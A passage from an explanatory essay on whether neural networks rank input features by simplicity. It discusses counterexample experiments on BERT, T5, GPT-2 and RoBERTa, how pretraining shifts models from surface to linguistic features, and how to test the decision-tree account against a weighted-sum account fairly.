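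The researchers then replaced a small share of the training sentences with ones that contradicted the surface rule. Each value of the surface feature now occurred with both labels, so a strict tree should have switched to the linguistic feature at once. For most models, the smallest share of counterexamples tested was not enough to cause the switch, which is evidence against strict exclusion.

The trade-off between data and complexity fits better. If a share ε of N training sentences break the surface rule, with nothing to mark them, the labels cost about N × H(ε) extra bits, where H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε). A model should switch when this exceeds the extra cost of the linguistic rule. With 10,000 sentences, the results imply roughly these costs:

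| Words of pretraining | Counterexamples needed for the switch | Implied extra cost of the linguistic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | more than 1% | over 810 bits |
| 10 million or 100 million | 0.3% to 1% | 290 to 810 bits |
| 1 billion | 0.1% to 0.3% | 110 to 290 bits |
| About 30 billion | sometimes none | near zero for some pairs of features |

These are averages over many pairs of features and rest on the assumption that training finds the simplest rule, so only the direction is reliable. Warstadt and colleagues did not measure complexity themselves.

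In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) calculated the prequential code length of each feature separately, then fine-tuned models on data in which a spurious feature usually accompanied the target feature that determined the label. In one case, the target feature was agreement between subject and verb, as in "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman", and the spurious feature was a singular noun just before the verb.

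Lovering and colleagues added counterexamples, which had the spurious feature without the target, until the model classified the test sentences almost perfectly. Across 20 datasets, models needed fewer counterexamples when the target was easier to extract relative to the spurious feature. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. The experiment comes close to the fair test proposed earlier, because they measured how easy each feature was to extract separately from which feature the model used. The results support the idea that ease of extraction affects priority, although they note that they haven't shown it to be the cause.

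The training data also happen to fit a tree that splits first on the spurious feature, because the label is always "no" when that feature is absent and otherwise depends on the target.

| Spurious feature | Target feature | In training | Tree, spurious feature first | Target feature only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | yes | yes | yes |
| absent | absent | yes | no | no |
| present | absent | yes | no | no |
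| absent | present | no | no | yes |

Only the last row separates a model that has stopped using the spurious feature from one that still checks it first. Lovering and colleagues left this case out of their English tests because such sentences are often hard to generate. A nearly perfect score on those tests shows that a model has learned to use the target feature, but the model may still check the spurious feature first.

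An experiment with artificial sequences of numbers tested the last row. When the target was as easy to extract as the spurious feature, errors disappeared after a few counterexamples. When the target was harder to extract, errors persisted until counterexamples were common. A tree predicts those errors, but so does a weighted sum that gives each feature one point and outputs "yes" only when the total is above 1.5. The experiment therefore doesn't support one account over the other.

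### How pretraining changes the order

The right choice for a missing word often depends on which noun is the subject and what form its verb should take, so pretraining builds internal features that track grammar. Fine-tuning then only has to connect an existing feature to the label, which takes far fewer examples than constructing one from the words. In a tree that puts the simplest feature first, a grammatical feature could therefore move above one that is simpler in the raw text.

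Detecting the word "the" is easy by almost any fixed measure of complexity, yet the published RoBERTa usually relied on the linguistic feature when the two conflicted, even without counterexamples. Intuition also poorly predicts which surface features a model will use. Most of the models rarely used sentence length, but they had a strong bias toward using whether a sentence was in title case.

A model can represent a feature without giving it priority. Models pretrained on 100 million words could already learn the linguistic features in isolation, but they began to prefer them only somewhere between 1 billion and 30 billion words. Lovering and colleagues' results suggest that a feature takes priority only once it is about as easy to extract as its rival. Measuring both features' code lengths at each stage of pretraining would show whether the preference changes when the order of the code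 lengths changes. Researchers could also train a model on grammar before fine-tuning it, to make the linguistic feature easier to extract, and check whether that feature then takes priority.

Earlier training on language may have a similar effect on vision. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard vision encoders mostly followed texture when texture and shape conflicted, while encoders trained with guidance from language followed shape more often. This shows a change in preference, but it can't show that shape had become the simpler feature without a separate measure of each feature's complexity.

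### Choosing the features in advance

Testing Du's claim on a natural dataset requires choosing which features to rank. With 10,000 features there are almost 50 million pairs, far too many for separate conflict tests. The number of features is also a choice. Fel and colleagues chose to extract ten per class, and a different number could have split or merged them. Features with familiar names can be hard to separate too. Burgert and colleagues point out that the "textures" in the standard test also contain colour and pieces of shape.

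A strict decision tree can look like a weighted sum if researchers overlook one of its features. Suppose a network first checks whether a photograph is sharp, then uses texture in sharp images and shape in blurred ones. Researchers who listed only texture and shape would see the network follow texture in some images and shape in others, and might conclude that it computes a weighted sum of the two. This could happen in practice because Fel and colleagues found features that respond to low image quality, which few people would think to include.

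With thousands of features to choose from, a researcher who has already seen the network's errors can probably find a tree that fits them, even if the tree is wrong. To test the tree fairly, the researcher would extract the features and measure their complexity on one set of images, fix the list and the order, and then predict which wrong label the network will give each image in a new set where those features conflict. The researcher would also make predictions from a weighted sum of the same features, using the same amount of data and a similar number of adjustable values, so that neither description wins just by being more flexible.
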